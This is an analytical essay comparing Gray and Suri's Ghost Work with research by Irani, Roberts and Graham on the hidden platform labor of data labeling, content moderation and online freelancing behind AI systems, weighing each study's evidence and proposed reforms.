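# Ghost Work by Mary L. Gray and Siddharth Suri, Compared with Other Research on the Hidden Labor Behind AI

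## What Ghost Work studied and what it argues

*Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, is a book about the people paid to do work behind websites, phone apps and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They label pictures used to train software to recognize objects, judge whether search results are useful, and review posts that users have reported. They find this work through on-demand labor platforms, which are websites or programs that send out tasks and pay by the task or project, usually without employing the workers. Customers tend to assume that software did the job alone. Gray and Suri call this labor "ghost work" because it is hard to see and "often intentionally hidden".

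Other scholars have studied the same hidden labor. Lilly Irani examined Amazon's task marketplace, Sarah T. Roberts the screening of social media posts, Mark Graham the geography of online work, and Kate Crawford the resources and labor that AI uses.

Gray and Suri define ghost work by the conditions of a job rather than the task. Gray told Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review that a job arguably becomes ghost work when the seller claims that no humans are involved. Captioning a video could therefore be ghost work at one company and ordinary contract work at another. In *Ghosts in the Shell*, a review for the legal site Jotwell, Matt Bodie (2019) noted that Gray and Suri sometimes include all sorts of platform workers, although the term mainly refers to the unseen person who supplies judgment inside an AI system. This loose definition makes it difficult to count ghost workers.

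### The authors

Gray and Suri both worked at Microsoft Research. Gray, who also held a faculty post at Indiana University, studies how people use technology in everyday life. After joining Microsoft, she asked engineers there who labeled and cleaned the data for their AI systems. According to The Verge, some did not know, and others did not want to know because they feared finding unsavory working conditions.

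Suri, by contrast, had spent years hiring the workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk for online behavioral experiments, but he didn't know any of them. Audiences at his lectures kept asking who they were. He would give an average age and say that most were women, and five minutes later the same person would ask again. "I didn't really have an answer," he recalled at an event covered in Fordham Law News' *Ghosts in the Machine* (2020). The collaboration combined Gray's fieldwork with Suri's surveys and large-scale experiments.

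### How a program hires a person

An application programming interface (API) defines the instructions that one program accepts from another and what each one does. A programmer's instructions normally go to a processor, but Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace Amazon opened in 2005, offered an API that sends them to people.

A requester, the person or company offering work, posts a batch of small tasks with a description and a price. Workers browse the list and claim the tasks they want. The requester either accepts a worker's answer and pays for it, or rejects it and pays nothing. A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rating, the share of submitted tasks that requesters have accepted. Many requesters admit only workers with high ratings. Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016), in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, reported that even a rating in the low nineties excludes a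 worker from most tasks, so a rejection can cost far more than the few cents the task would have paid. Requesters often send the same question to several workers and keep the majority's answer. They see each worker's identification code, but not their name, age or sex. Computer scientists call this arrangement human computation. The program does what it can, sends the rest to people, and combines the results.

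Gray and Suri's main illustration is an Uber ride in Chicago. The driver, "Sam", has shaved off his beard, so the selfie he took that morning doesn't match the photo on file, and Uber's identity check suspends his account. The two photos go to CrowdFlower, a company that sells quick access to a pool of task workers, and "Ayesha", at her kitchen table in Hyderabad, claims the job. She earns nothing if a timer runs out before she answers. She decides that the eyes and dimples match and clicks "okay", and Sam's account reopens as he pulls up to the curb. Somebody else may then review her answer, and if it falls short she loses the fee, with no meaningful way to complain.

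The scene is partly invented. Gray and Suri spent time with workers like Ayesha but say they never saw this task. They estimate that such exchanges occur in roughly one of every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or about 13,000 a day.

Ayesha steps in when a running system returns an uncertain result. Other workers produce training data earlier in the process, labeling the examples from which software learns. To find pictures of a "camelback couch", a search engine first needs at least a few hundred pictures that somebody has labeled that way. Justin, a stay-at-home father who did such tasks, didn't know what a camelback couch was and spent a long time looking up furniture terms before he could answer.

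### Five years, two countries, four platforms

The research began in 2013 and ran for five years in the United States and India, which Gray and Suri identify as the two countries with the largest pools of on-demand labor. It included more than 200 interviews, tens of thousands of survey responses, and dozens of behavioral experiments and network analyses. Interviews revealed practices that nobody had thought to measure, and Gray and Suri then used surveys and large online tasks to gauge roughly how common those practices were.

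Gray, Ali and colleagues describe the Indian half of the study in detail. Gray spent six months there, and two research assistants stayed for the full 18 months of fieldwork. They interviewed people in homes, cafés and parks, watched them work, and accompanied them to cricket fields, mosques and temples. A questionnaire on MTurk attracts workers who like questionnaires, so the team also placed a link to the survey inside picture-labeling and email-sorting tasks. All the interviews and surveys in that paper were in English, which excluded workers who knew little of the language.

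| Platform | Work | How it organizes workers | Survey respondents, 2013–14 | Interviews in India, 2013–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | Small tasks for any requester | Open marketplace | 451 | 62 |
| Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS) | Microsoft's own tasks, such as judging search queries | Marketplace, with workers supplied by outside vendors | 684 | 33 |
| LeadGenius | Finding sales contacts for companies | Scheduled shifts, group chat, junior managers | 188 | 21 |
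| Amara | Captioning and translating video | Small teams with a lead translator | 168 | 2 |

Some respondents used more than one platform; the total was 1,364 surveys.

Gray and Suri write that every large technology company has an internal platform like Microsoft's UHRS. An outside researcher cannot simply open an account on one and post a survey, as anyone can on MTurk. As Microsoft employees, Gray and Suri were able to survey UHRS workers, whom outsiders would have struggled even to find. These workers made up about half of their survey respondents.

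The same access raises doubts about whether Gray and Suri could report freely, since Microsoft built one of the four platforms, uses the work done on it, and paid them both. The evidence is mixed. They name the platform, UHRS, and describe Kala, a Bangalore engineer turned housewife who can rarely find enough tasks there to fill 15 hours a week. Their *Ghost Work Reader's Guide* (2019) also discusses Microsoft's "permatemps", contract staff who did the same jobs as permanent employees for years. Roughly 8,000 of them shared a $97 million settlement in 2000. But the guide gives an earnings figure for MTurk and, for UHRS, only the workers' age, sex and education. There may be an innocent reason for the omission, but it prevents readers of the guide from comparing Microsoft's rates with Amazon's.

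### Who does the work, for what pay, and why

Gray and Suri sort workers by how much they do. Experimentalists open an account, try a task or two and usually leave. One of them, Justin, quit MTurk within a month and called it "exploitative". Regulars come back for a few hours when they can. Always-on workers have turned ghost work into a full-time job. Roughly a fifth of the workers do about four-fifths of the work. At Amara, the top 10 to 20 percent of workers do 80 to 90 percent of it. Gray and Suri argue that platforms profit from all three groups, since even a dormant account makes the available workforce look larger to customers.

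Joan, an "always on" worker in Houston, cares for her 81-year-old mother and reviews pictures that social media users have flagged as offensive. After years of practice, she can make about $40 in an average ten-hour day, or $4 an hour, which is about 55 percent of the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Her case seems ordinary, since according to the guide only 4 percent of MTurk workers make more than $7.25 an hour. This figure is Gray and Suri's own, and it seems to fit poorly with their claim in the book that experienced workers can match the hourly wages of entry-level service jobs.

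The same dollars go further in Chennai. Kumuda, whose largest source of income is MTurk, makes nearly 25,000 rupees (about $350) a month, more than her husband or anyone else in her town.

In the 1,729 surveys that Gray and Suri analyzed for the book, money was the main motive for 46 to 71 percent of workers, depending on the platform. The rest mainly wanted to learn skills, gain experience, use free time or be their own boss. Workers were more likely to give these reasons if they had other sources of income, had more education, were younger or lived outside the United States. Gray and Suri suspect a selection effect, since an Indian worker who already has a computer, an internet connection and good English probably has some financial security too.

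To judge how freely people choose ghost work, Gray and Suri compare it with what they call "plan B", the low-paid service job with unpredictable shifts that is often the real alternative. Some people have no alternative. Lakshya, a mechanical engineer in Delhi who was paralyzed from the waist down in an accident, faced a year of rejections before turning to UHRS, where he worked almost 200 hours in one month. The interface reduces him to a code, but this also keeps requesters from discriminating against him. Gray and Suri accept that people's willingness to put up with ghost work reflects plan B more than the merits of ghost work. This seems right, and it means we cannot tell from the survey answers about motive whether the jobs are good.

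### How many ghost workers are there?

Nobody knows how many people do ghost work. Gray and Suri's headline figure is 20 million people in the United States, from a 2016 Pew Research Center survey. Pew asked about gig earnings in general. According to the guide, 8 percent of working-age adults had earned money from tasks "either offline or on", which can include visible work such as cleaning houses or driving passengers. The book nevertheless gives 20 million as the best estimate of people "involved in ghost work", while acknowledging that no other count corroborates it. Kirkus Reviews misreported the figure as 20 million people worldwide.

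Ghost Work also cites two lower estimates. Researchers at the JPMorgan Chase Institute found that 4.3 percent of US adults, or 10.73 million people, had held an online platform job at least once between 2015 and 2016. Lawrence Mishel's team at the Economic Policy Institute estimated that 0.5 to 1 percent of working adults, or 1.25 to 2.5 million people, worked in the on-demand gig economy. Gray and Suri object that Mishel's team relied on a study of Uber drivers and assumed that ride-hailing makes up most gig work. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Pew's estimate, because none of the three estimates separates hidden information work from other gig work. The number of people who label data and review content could be well below all three.

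### A crowd that talks

MTurk gives workers no way to talk to one another, and requesters had generally treated them as isolated individuals. Gray, Suri and their co-authors tested that assumption in two papers published before the book.

In the first, Gray, Ali and colleagues drew on 118 interviews in India and the 1,364 surveys, and found that workers cooperated in three ways. They helped each other get past administrative obstacles. Joseph, a student in Kerala, could not get his address accepted for an MTurk account, so he used another man's account and gave him 20 percent of the earnings. Workers also told each other about good tasks, sometimes by ringing a friend's phone and hanging up before the call cost anything. Finally, they shared the work itself, as when Kala asked her teenage sons whether an English phrase was indecent.

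To measure how widely workers shared news of tasks, the team paid MTurk workers 25 cents to drop a pin on a world map and say how they had found the task. Of the 4,856 responses, 41.3 percent came from workers who had found it through an online forum and 36.0 percent from workers who had found it by searching MTurk. Workers tell each other about jobs that pay a quarter for less than a minute's work, and the authors concede that the numbers may depend on the task. Help with the work itself looks less common. Only about 10 percent of survey respondents said they would typically turn to a forum, friend or relative when instructions were confusing.

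In the second paper, *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016) tried to map the whole network. They paid workers $1 to invent a nickname, answer some questions, swap nicknames with any MTurk workers they knew, and enter those contacts on a shared map. The task took about ten minutes, so the pay came to about $6 an hour, which was more than Joan's average but below the minimum wage. Over August and September 2015, 10,354 people took part, and 1,389 of them (13.4 percent) were linked to at least one other worker. About 90 percent of the links ran through forums.

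Connected workers did somewhat better than unconnected ones. Their mean approval rating was 98.6 percent, compared with 97.4 percent, and 11.4 percent of them held Amazon's "Masters" badge for quality, compared with 6.9 percent. They also tended to find the researchers' task sooner. Yin and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Contacts may help workers succeed, or workers who stay long enough to succeed may pick up contacts.

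Nearly 87 percent of participants reported no link, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the crowd as "a collaborative network". The mismatch comes partly from the measure, which counts workers as unconnected if they read a forum every day but trade nicknames with nobody. Of all participants, 59.1 percent used at least one forum. Still, the tight social network that Gray and Suri describe in the guide is probably limited to the committed minority. Their account allows for this, since they attribute mutual help to the regulars and the always-on.

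### The argument

The book's central claim is that "the desire to eliminate human labor always generates new tasks for humans." Gray and Suri call this the paradox of automation's last mile. The "last mile" is the part of a job that still needs a person because software cannot yet do it. Suppose a company wants software to remove indecent pictures. The software can handle the clear cases but not the rest, so the company hires people to judge those. Their answers help train the next version, and that particular batch of work shrinks. By then engineers have thought of something harder to automate, which the software cannot fully do, so the company hires people again.

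Gray and Suri support their claim that automation always creates new tasks for people mostly with historical examples. Textile mills in Lowell, Massachusetts, in the late 1800s paid farm families to finish by hand the shirt parts that were too delicate for the machines. Content moderation on its present scale did not exist until the web became a mass medium. A few such cases cannot show that this always happens, and elsewhere Gray and Suri write only that nobody can be sure the last mile will ever be completed. The claim is also only about whether new tasks appear. It would hold even if each round of automation required fewer people than the one before, or if the work paid less.

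Gray and Suri call the way platforms treat these workers "algorithmic cruelty", meaning the thoughtless processing of human effort by software that cannot think or feel for anyone. Workers lose accounts and final payments with no explanation and nobody to appeal to. They look for tasks and teach themselves the rules in unpaid time, so they now bear the recruiting and training costs that employers used to cover. Bargaining power is also uneven, since a tenth of MTurk's requesters post 98 to 99 percent of the tasks.

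In a 2016 survey that Gray and Suri ran with Pew, 30 percent of gig workers had gone unpaid for work at least once. That figure alone does not show that platforms are worse than what came before, since the Freelancers Union found that 70 percent of freelancers had at least one client who failed to pay. Unlike ghost workers, though, freelancers can usually call someone about an unpaid invoice.

The book is milder than its subtitle, *How to Stop Silicon Valley from Building a New Global Underclass*, suggests. Gray and Suri write that on-demand employment is "neither inherently good nor bad", and that it becomes ghost work when the law leaves it undefined and customers cannot see it. They cite LeadGenius and Amara as evidence that this can be avoided. LeadGenius set a minimum wage, provided mentors and promoted some workers to full-time jobs. Amara let people choose between paid and volunteer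 work and organized them in teams. Both examples are modest. Amara paid an average of about 350 people a month, and LeadGenius expected at least 20 hours a week, which removed some of the freedom that drew people to task work.

### The proposed reforms

The book's conclusion proposes technical and legal remedies. On the technical side, Gray and Suri want platforms to help workers communicate and collaborate, and to let them carry their reputation from one platform to another. An MTurk worker with a 99 percent approval rating could then switch platforms without starting from nothing. Gray and Suri also propose a "good work code" for platforms and the companies that use them. In the introduction, they call for truth in advertising, so that customers learn when a service presented as automated relies on people.

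Gray and Suri's larger proposals concern the state. They want a safety net that does not depend on the hours or place of work, through public benefits or a universal basic income, and penalties for employers who misclassify workers or pay them late or not at all. Unions, or similar bodies, would match workers with jobs and take up grievances over pay. Asked where to begin, Gray picked universal healthcare and said employees of the big technology companies should be among those demanding it, according to Harvard Law School's *The hidden labor supporting algorithms*. She has also said that better-designed platforms will not be enough. "This is not a market problem; this is a social problem," she said at the Fordham event, arguing that working conditions have always needed policy to fix them.

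Gray and Suri also call for a new legal definition of employment that no longer depends on full-time work, but this is the least developed part of their program. Bodie found them vague about what the new category would contain and called the superficiality "frustrating". He pointed out that they had passed over a starting point in the Fair Labor Standards Act, the US law on minimum wages and overtime, which already covers work that an employer will "suffer or permit". The book does not answer whether a requester who accepts Joan's labels through an API has permitted her to work in that sense.

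## Irani on Mechanical Turk and Roberts on content moderation

US employment law does little to help MTurk workers when a requester keeps their work and refuses to pay. In 2008 two graduate students, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, looked for another way to protect these workers and built a tool for them. Irani had spent four years as a designer at Google, where she disliked how the company treated its data workers. Much of her research since building the tool concerns what happened to it.

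### Turkopticon

Irani and Silberman's 2013 paper, *Turkopticon*, reports that they began by paying workers on MTurk to write a "Workers' Bill of Rights". Of the 67 people who answered, 35 said requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, 26 wanted faster payment, and only 7 asked for a minimum wage or minimum payment per task. Several wanted a union, and several others volunteered that they did not. The survey was small and informal, but it showed that workers agreed on little beyond their everyday grievances, so Irani and Silberman focused their design on those.

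Turkopticon, which they launched in January 2009, is a website and a browser extension that adds a button beside each requester's name in Amazon's task list. Workers who hover over the button see the requester's average scores for pay, speed of payment, fairness in judging work and responsiveness to messages, with a link to written reviews. The site partly hides reviewers' email addresses to protect them from retaliation, but it links each review to the same person's other reviews, which makes it easier to spot requesters praising themselves. The name is a joke about the panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching, since Turkopticon lets workers watch the requesters.

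The first 300 reviews came from workers paid by Dolores Labs, later called CrowdFlower, the company that hires Ayesha in Gray and Suri's Uber scene. In *Operating an employer reputation system*, Silberman and Irani recall that the company's co-founder expected reviews to reward good requesters and considered his firm one of them, but by 2016 the company had more low ratings than any other requester.

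The reviews carried useful information. In a 2014 experiment that Silberman and Irani describe, economists found that requesters with good Turkopticon reputations paid effective wages about 40 percent higher than those with neutral or bad ones, and attracted workers nearly twice as fast. It is less clear how much the reviews improved requesters' conduct, though one requester told Silberman and Irani that a bad reputation made it effectively impossible to attract workers who would do the job well.

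### Why requesters don't see the workers

The 2013 paper's main argument is that human computation relies on keeping workers invisible. Amazon sold MTurk alongside its data storage and computing services, and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, introduced it in 2006 as "human-as-a-service". A programmer who rents computing power doesn't need to know which machine runs the code or who keeps that machine running, and MTurk lets programmers use human labor in the same way, without needing to know who does the work.

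Requesters save money when workers stay invisible, because a requester with thousands of workers cannot deal with each one. Dahn Tamir, who posted tasks on a large scale, told Irani that the time spent looking at a worker's email costs more than the task paid. The head of one crowdsourcing startup treated complaints as data, and his team would look at the algorithm if enough workers objected to a rejection. They rarely reversed the decision, so a complaint could improve the software without getting the worker paid.

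Irani and Silberman also argue that web forms and APIs help employers see themselves as builders of innovative technology rather than as employers who neglect working conditions. In *The Cultural Work of Microwork*, Irani (2015) extends this argument to status, claiming that systems like MTurk produce the difference between "innovative" and "menial" laborers. Along with the tasks themselves, the division of labor and the software interface help determine who belongs in each group. They also ease the discomfort that people in the technology industry might otherwise feel about the arrangement.

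*Stories We Tell About Labor* (Irani and Silberman, 2016) gives the example of a startup that sells semi-automated translation and buys the translations on MTurk. Its founders may know little about translating, but investors value it more highly because they see a software company rather than a labor company. The translators who supply the knowledge get the low-status role. "Menial" is also a poor description of the workforce. Nearly 58 percent of the most active MTurk workers had at least a bachelor's degree, according to figures one worker compiled. Another worker ran a backup copy of Turkopticon for times when the main server was slow, at first without the knowledge of Turkopticon's founders.

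Gray and Suri describe the same concealment, but their Uber scene is mostly about what the customer doesn't see, while Irani is more interested in what the employer gains by not looking. This difference affects the remedy, because passengers would learn about Ayesha through the truth in advertising that Gray and Suri want, but it would not lead a requester to read a worker's email.

### Mass rejections

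Requesters sometimes reject an entire batch of work, through a software error or to avoid paying. Suppose two workers with perfect records each lose 80 tasks this way in one day. If one has 500 earlier approvals and the other has 100,000, the first worker's rating falls to 86 percent (500 out of 580), while the second's falls only to 99.9 percent. Both lose the same pay, but the newer worker also loses access to most of the tasks on the site. To reach 95 percent, she would need 1,020 approvals in a row on the tasks still open to her.

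In 2021 Turkopticon's organizers petitioned Amazon to count only ten rejections a day toward a worker's rating when a requester rejected all the work. The newer worker in the example would then drop to 500 out of 510, or 98 percent, and the veteran's rating would barely change. Neither would be paid for the 80 tasks, because requesters could still reject them. The limit also would not help if the rejections arrived ten a day for eight days. The organizers chose this modest request because workers who disagreed about much else agreed on it.

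Amazon did not grant it. Irani (2025), in *Turkopticon*, a later chapter with the same main title as the 2013 paper, quotes an organizer's account of the last meeting. The committee had gathered a few thousand signatures and brought a worker whose rating had fallen too low for her to keep working on the platform. According to the organizer, Amazon's representatives admitted that the rejections were unfair but said they could not remove them from workers' records. In 2022, AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. Amazon acknowledged the error six months later but refused to compensate anyone. The unpaid wages came to only $700, so the damage to their ratings probably mattered more to many of the workers.

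### From a tool to an organization

Irani acknowledges that ten years of workers warning one another through Turkopticon did not produce an organized struggle against the rules that caused the harm. Amazon left those rules alone while Turkopticon's volunteers and the worker forums repaired the damage for free, and the volunteers burned out. Irani and Silberman had warned in their 2013 paper that the tool "sustains and legitimizes AMT by helping safeguard its workers." Irani also overstates participation when she writes that 20,000 workers a month used Turkopticon to write reviews at its peak. Her 2016 papers with Silberman give 20,000 as the number of monthly visitors and put the number of reviewers at about 1,000.

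In 2019 Irani won a grant to rebuild Turkopticon and held a series of workshops, inviting everyone who had ever contributed to the project. Forty workers took part, and some of them formed a committee that now runs it. Only MTurk workers vote on key decisions. Handing over the software was harder. Irani found two workers who wanted to learn to code, but the system required skills that take years to learn. Volunteer engineers now maintain it under the committee's direction.

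The committee has had some success with individual cases, such as getting wrongly suspended accounts reinstated. It also sends Amazon a weekly report on bad requesters. This somewhat resembles the unpaid repair work that Irani wanted to end, although donations now help pay for organizers' time. The committee has not won the demands of its campaigns. One difficulty is that US antitrust law treats independent contractors as separate businesses and may regard joint bargaining over pay as price fixing. In 2024 the committee extended its work to all data workers because MTurk was no longer the main place where people label data for AI.

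This history complicates Gray and Suri's "ultimately hopeful account" of people who share tips, tasks and company. Irani saw the same generosity on the forums, but she also saw workers who were afraid to discuss organizing there because arguments over what a good worker should expect could turn into what they called "mega-drama". Gray and Suri write that businesses "have no clue how much they profit" from workers' networks, while Irani thinks Amazon took advantage of them.

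Irani has the stronger evidence on this point, since she watched one network for 15 years, while Gray and Suri's study ended before the petition. But Gray and Suri never claim that mutual help is enough, and their larger reforms depend on the state. Irani's evidence bears more directly on their technical proposals. Better communication channels between workers would not by themselves change Amazon's rules. A portable reputation could make matters worse, because a worker would carry an unfair 86 percent rating to the next platform.

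Irani also writes that MTurk workers are often frustrated when social scientists and other self-appointed experts speak for them about their lives and hopes. This concern applies to *Ghost Work*, though she does not direct it at the book. She and Silberman had learned of this frustration from their own publicity. Workers complained that news stories cast the two designers as saviors and everyone else as helpless. Kristy Milland, who ran the forum Turker Nation, pointed out that reports of workers earning $1 or $2 an hour had attracted new requesters who expected to pay that little. Irani and Silberman then began refusing to help journalists who would not also interview workers. The 2025 chapter reprints the organizers' own statements at length, and one of the organizers reviewed the chapter before publication.

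By that standard, *Ghost Work* is a conventional study. Gray and Suri chose the quotations and wrote the proposals themselves, though they say that workers understand this labor better than any engineer or policy maker. Irani's method has its own bias. Organizers are few and unusually committed, whereas a paid survey can reach people who would never attend a meeting. Irani also says she leaves out details that might put the organizers at a tactical disadvantage.

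### Moderation as an occupation

Gray and Suri present judging flagged pictures, the work Joan does, as one task among many. Sarah T. Roberts, an information scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, treats it as an occupation. She began studying it in 2010, as a graduate student in Illinois, after reading a newspaper story about an Iowa company whose staff screened images posted online. Her friends and professors had never heard of the job, and some asked whether computers did it.

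Roberts named the work commercial content moderation, which distinguishes it from the moderating that volunteers do on forums. Her book *Behind the Screen* (2019) draws on long interviews with moderators, including contractors at a large Silicon Valley company that she calls MegaTech and employees of outsourcing firms in Manila. She sorts their workplaces into four types. Some moderators work in-house at the platform, even if another firm employs them. Others work for boutique agencies that manage brands' online presence, or in call centers run by business process outsourcing companies, which take over other firms' routine work. The fourth type is the task marketplace, such as MTurk. Joan works in this type, but Roberts's most detailed evidence comes from the other three.

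Moderators had signed agreements not to discuss their work, so Roberts disguised the people and the companies. She argues that this secrecy serves the platforms, which would rather not explain how they decide what stays up or admit how much disturbing material they receive. At MegaTech, moderators worked beside permanent employees but on contracts limited to a year. After a compulsory break they could return for one more year, and then they had to leave and deal on their own with any psychological trouble that appeared later.

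The moderators watched violence, sexual abuse and racist abuse for whole shifts. They said the images came back to them at home, and they were reluctant to burden partners or friends with what they had seen. Some drank more. "I call myself a sin-eater," one said, after the figure in folklore who takes on the sins of the dead. These are personal accounts from a small number of people, so they show the kinds of harm the job can do but not how common those harms are.

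Roberts's approach brings out the effect of repetition. Thousands of indecent pictures, mixed with footage of killings, may be serious even if a single picture is trivial. *Ghost Work* makes this easy to miss because its main moderation scenes are almost comic. When Kala asks her sons for help, they giggle at how she pronounces "chick flick". Gray and Suri present this as a family helping out, and the phrase was harmless. But the arrangement also let two children screen material for Microsoft without pay, with no guarantee that the next item would be as mild. Gray and Suri had come across the more serious problem, since the book's bibliography at ghostwork.info (2020) lists a 2017 news story about Google employees who sued over exposure to pornography.

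Roberts's approach tends to miss people who never think of themselves as moderators. Joan switches between flagged pictures and other tasks and has no colleagues, supervisor or shift. A company could easily leave her out of a count of its moderators, and a study that starts from moderation offices would not find her. Gray and Suri find her because they start from the platform. Their surveys also let them compare motives and working hours across many more people than Roberts interviewed. Joan may face both sets of problems, since she sees offensive material all day and has no employer who owes her counseling.

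### Was *Ghost Work* first?

Gray and Suri write that when they began in 2013, "the only people in the conversation were economists, computer scientists, and businesspeople." They say all three groups judged the on-demand labor market by its efficiency and its effect on a company's profits.

Taken literally, this is wrong. Roberts had been studying moderators for three years, and Irani and Silberman had been at work for five. Irani and Silberman presented their paper on worker invisibility in the spring of 2013, and it cites a 2010 article by the labor lawyer Alek Felstiner on employment law in crowdsourcing. Irani's article on "innovative" and "menial" labor is dated 2015 but appeared online in November 2013.

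One could rescue part of the statement by counting Irani as a computer scientist. Irani and Sengul-Jones, in *Difference Work*, describe her as both that and a cultural theorist. But then it is no longer true that computer scientists cared only about efficiency. The essay *interrupting invisibilities* recalls that hundreds of them heard the Turkopticon talk and that some voiced their own discomfort with crowdsourcing. Gray and Suri's bibliography even lists a 2011 paper by Benjamin Bederson and Alexander Quinn with the title *Web Workers Unite!*

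Gray and Suri make a narrower version of the claim on the same page, saying that they did something their "respective research fields had not" by learning about the range of ghost work and the lives of the people doing it. This is easier to defend as a claim about scale, because Irani and Silberman's founding survey had 67 responses and no earlier study of MTurk also had access to Microsoft's internal platform. It is unfair to Irani, who published in Suri's own field, if it means that Gray and Suri were the first to take an interest in the workers.

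They also call *Ghost Work* the first book to describe ghost work's role in building AI and the lives of the workers. That is probably correct, partly because the claim is so specific. *Behind the Screen* came out about a month later and deals with moderation rather than training data. Jeremias Prassl's *Humans as a Service* (2018) had already covered crowdworkers, but from the perspective of employment law.

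Irani knew of Gray and Suri's research before *Ghost Work* was published. Silberman and Irani cite a 2015 paper by Sara Kingsley, Gray and Suri on how few requesters post most of MTurk's tasks. They also cite a guide by Winter Mason and Suri to running behavioral experiments on MTurk, as an example of the papers that teach researchers to use the site and make using it socially acceptable. They therefore cite Suri as both a critic of the market and one of its customers. Irani's 2025 chapter cites neither *Ghost Work* nor Roberts, but its subject is Turkopticon's organizing, so the omission is not evidence that she rejects either book.

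## Graham on the planetary labour market and Crawford on AI as an extractive industry

Turkopticon's organizers know which company they need to persuade, but many people who work online don't know who their client is or whether any country's labor law protects them. Mark Graham, a geographer at the Oxford Internet Institute, has studied this problem with colleagues, partly through interviews with freelancers in Africa and Southeast Asia.

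### Global employers, local workers

Graham and Anwar, in *The global gig economy* (2019), argue that online platforms have created a "planetary labour market". Employers can hire almost anyone with an internet connection, but workers remain "tethered to the locales in which they go to bed every night". Location still matters because employers can look for workers wherever jobs are scarce and pay is low. Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta, in *Digital labour and development* (2017), had found this pattern in one large platform's records for March 2013. Of the 20 countries whose clients bought the most work, only Malaysia and India were not high-income, and workers in India and the Philippines did much of the work.

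Graham and Anwar illustrate their argument with a study that ran from 2014 to 2018. They interviewed 65 people in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Uganda who used Upwork, a platform where freelancers bid for jobs that clients advertise. They call the argument "largely conceptual" and chose interviewees for variety, so the cases show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

The jobs also differ from most of those in *Ghost Work*. *Hidden transcripts of the gig economy* (Anwar and Graham 2020), a second paper apparently based on the same interviews, lists 28 of the 65 workers as mainly clerical, 17 as sales and marketing workers and 14 as writers or translators. At least one, Kelly in Uganda, had labeled data for machine learning. But the study covers online freelancing in general, so its evidence about AI labor is indirect.

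### Five things a labor market must do

Graham and Anwar take their framework from the sociologist Ralph Fevre, who used a hiring fair in a Thomas Hardy novel to show what has to happen in any labor market. Employers must find out who is available, and workers must find out about jobs. Each side then checks the other, and they agree on terms. At the fair, farmers and laborers did all this face to face. Graham and Anwar argue that online platforms give employers the advantage at every step.

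An employer on Upwork can find workers on the other side of the world in minutes. Workers can also see far more jobs than they could locally, but an advertisement may contain almost no detail about the job, like one that described it only as "repetitive" work.

Employers and workers are even less equal in their ability to check each other. Employers see a worker's ratings, reviews and work history. Workers may see a client's location, feedback score and whether the payment method is verified, but often not who the client is. Eidi, a Kenyan data entry worker, spent more than a year on one project and knew only her line manager in Uganda. Kobi, in Ghana, sorted 5,000 questions by subject for an American client and guessed that they came from a tutoring website. Sometimes the person hiring is an intermediary. Workers then struggle to pursue unpaid wages, and they can't easily use what they learned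 to get a better job.

These inequalities carry over into pay. Adele, in South Africa, did a week of data entry for less than a dollar an hour because she needed a good review. Onochie, in Nigeria, refunded a client to avoid a bad review. Quinn, in Ghana, logged 40 hours for $400 but received $200. She complained to the platform but had not received the rest by the time of the interview.

### How crowded is the market?

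Graham and Anwar also used Upwork's listings to estimate how many people were competing for work. On 24 October 2018, they counted the searchable profiles in several countries, then counted the profiles whose owners had worked at least one hour and earned at least $1.

| Country | Searchable profiles | Ever worked an hour and earned $1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 581,717 | 23,845 | 4.1% |
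| Philippines | 164,757 | 18,869 | 11.5% |
| United Kingdom | 56,644 | 2,924 | 5.2% |
| South Africa | 12,723 | 593 | 4.7% |

Worldwide, the share was below 7 percent. Graham and Anwar conclude that a huge oversupply of labor pushes down pay. They warn in a note that many people may create profiles without meaning to look for work, and add that the figures could also be too low, since platforms have at times limited sign-ups from some countries.

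Idle profiles are probably a more serious problem than a note suggests. Gray and Suri found that many people open an account, try a task or two and leave. Some people also have several accounts. Isa, a Kenyan interviewee, used ten on Upwork to bid for more jobs. The country totals are also uncertain, because some African workers bought accounts that placed them in the United States or Europe. The count shows that signing up rarely leads to work, but it doesn't show how many people were looking for a job that day and couldn't find one.

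The interviews are better evidence of how hard it is to get started. More than half of the interviewees said they had searched for between a month and a year without winning a contract. Getting started may be even harder than this suggests, since a sample of working freelancers tends to leave out people who gave up.

Graham and Anwar nevertheless concede that the market gives many people work and income they could not otherwise get. For many potential workers, they write, the biggest problem is being excluded from these jobs, not how bad the jobs are. Anwar and Graham report that pay in their sample matched or exceeded that of local entry-level graduate jobs, although most workers earned low hourly rates and made up for it by working long hours. Gray and Suri make a similar point when they compare ghost work with "plan B". Graham and Anwar add that a bad job may be better than none, but that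 we should still ask why it is bad.

The opportunities also reflect older inequalities. In October 2018, 104 South Africans on the platform had completed 1,000 hours and earned $10,000, and 97 of them were white.

### Do workers compete or cooperate?

Gray and Suri emphasize how much workers help one another, whereas Graham and Anwar conclude that workers mostly relate to one another as competitors. Graham and Anwar found a few local groups of two or three freelancers who worked together closely, but more often people had no time for this. Mukondi, a Kenyan who did internet research for close to 80 hours a week, had a co-worker who had attended the same university in Nairobi, but the two had never met.

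Graham and Anwar finished their paper before *Ghost Work* came out, and neither work was a response to the other. Their paper cites Irani and Silberman's Turkopticon paper on how workers might organize.

Differences between the platforms probably explain some of the disagreement. An MTurk batch may contain many tasks at a fixed price, so a worker can tell a friend about it and still have plenty to do. An Upwork client usually needs one person for a job, and a friend who hears about it might offer to do it for less. Adele was angry at bidders in India and the Philippines who asked for so little. But MTurk workers compete too, and Gray and Suri write that they must claim a job within seconds or lose it to someone else.

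The choice of countries seems to matter less. Anwar and Graham's second paper found a great deal of mutual help among African freelancers, which would be surprising if they simply cooperated less than Indian ones. Workers shared computers and accounts, trained newcomers and warned one another about bad clients. Some of their Facebook groups had well over 10,000 members. The paper also cites Gray and Suri for the idea that online communication helps workers form social bonds and makes the work manageable.

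Some of the same people appear in both papers. In the first, Dabiku, a Kenyan freelancer, says local workers don't trust each other and even setting up meetings is difficult. In the second, he gives a Facebook group tips on winning contracts and passes some of his own work to local people.

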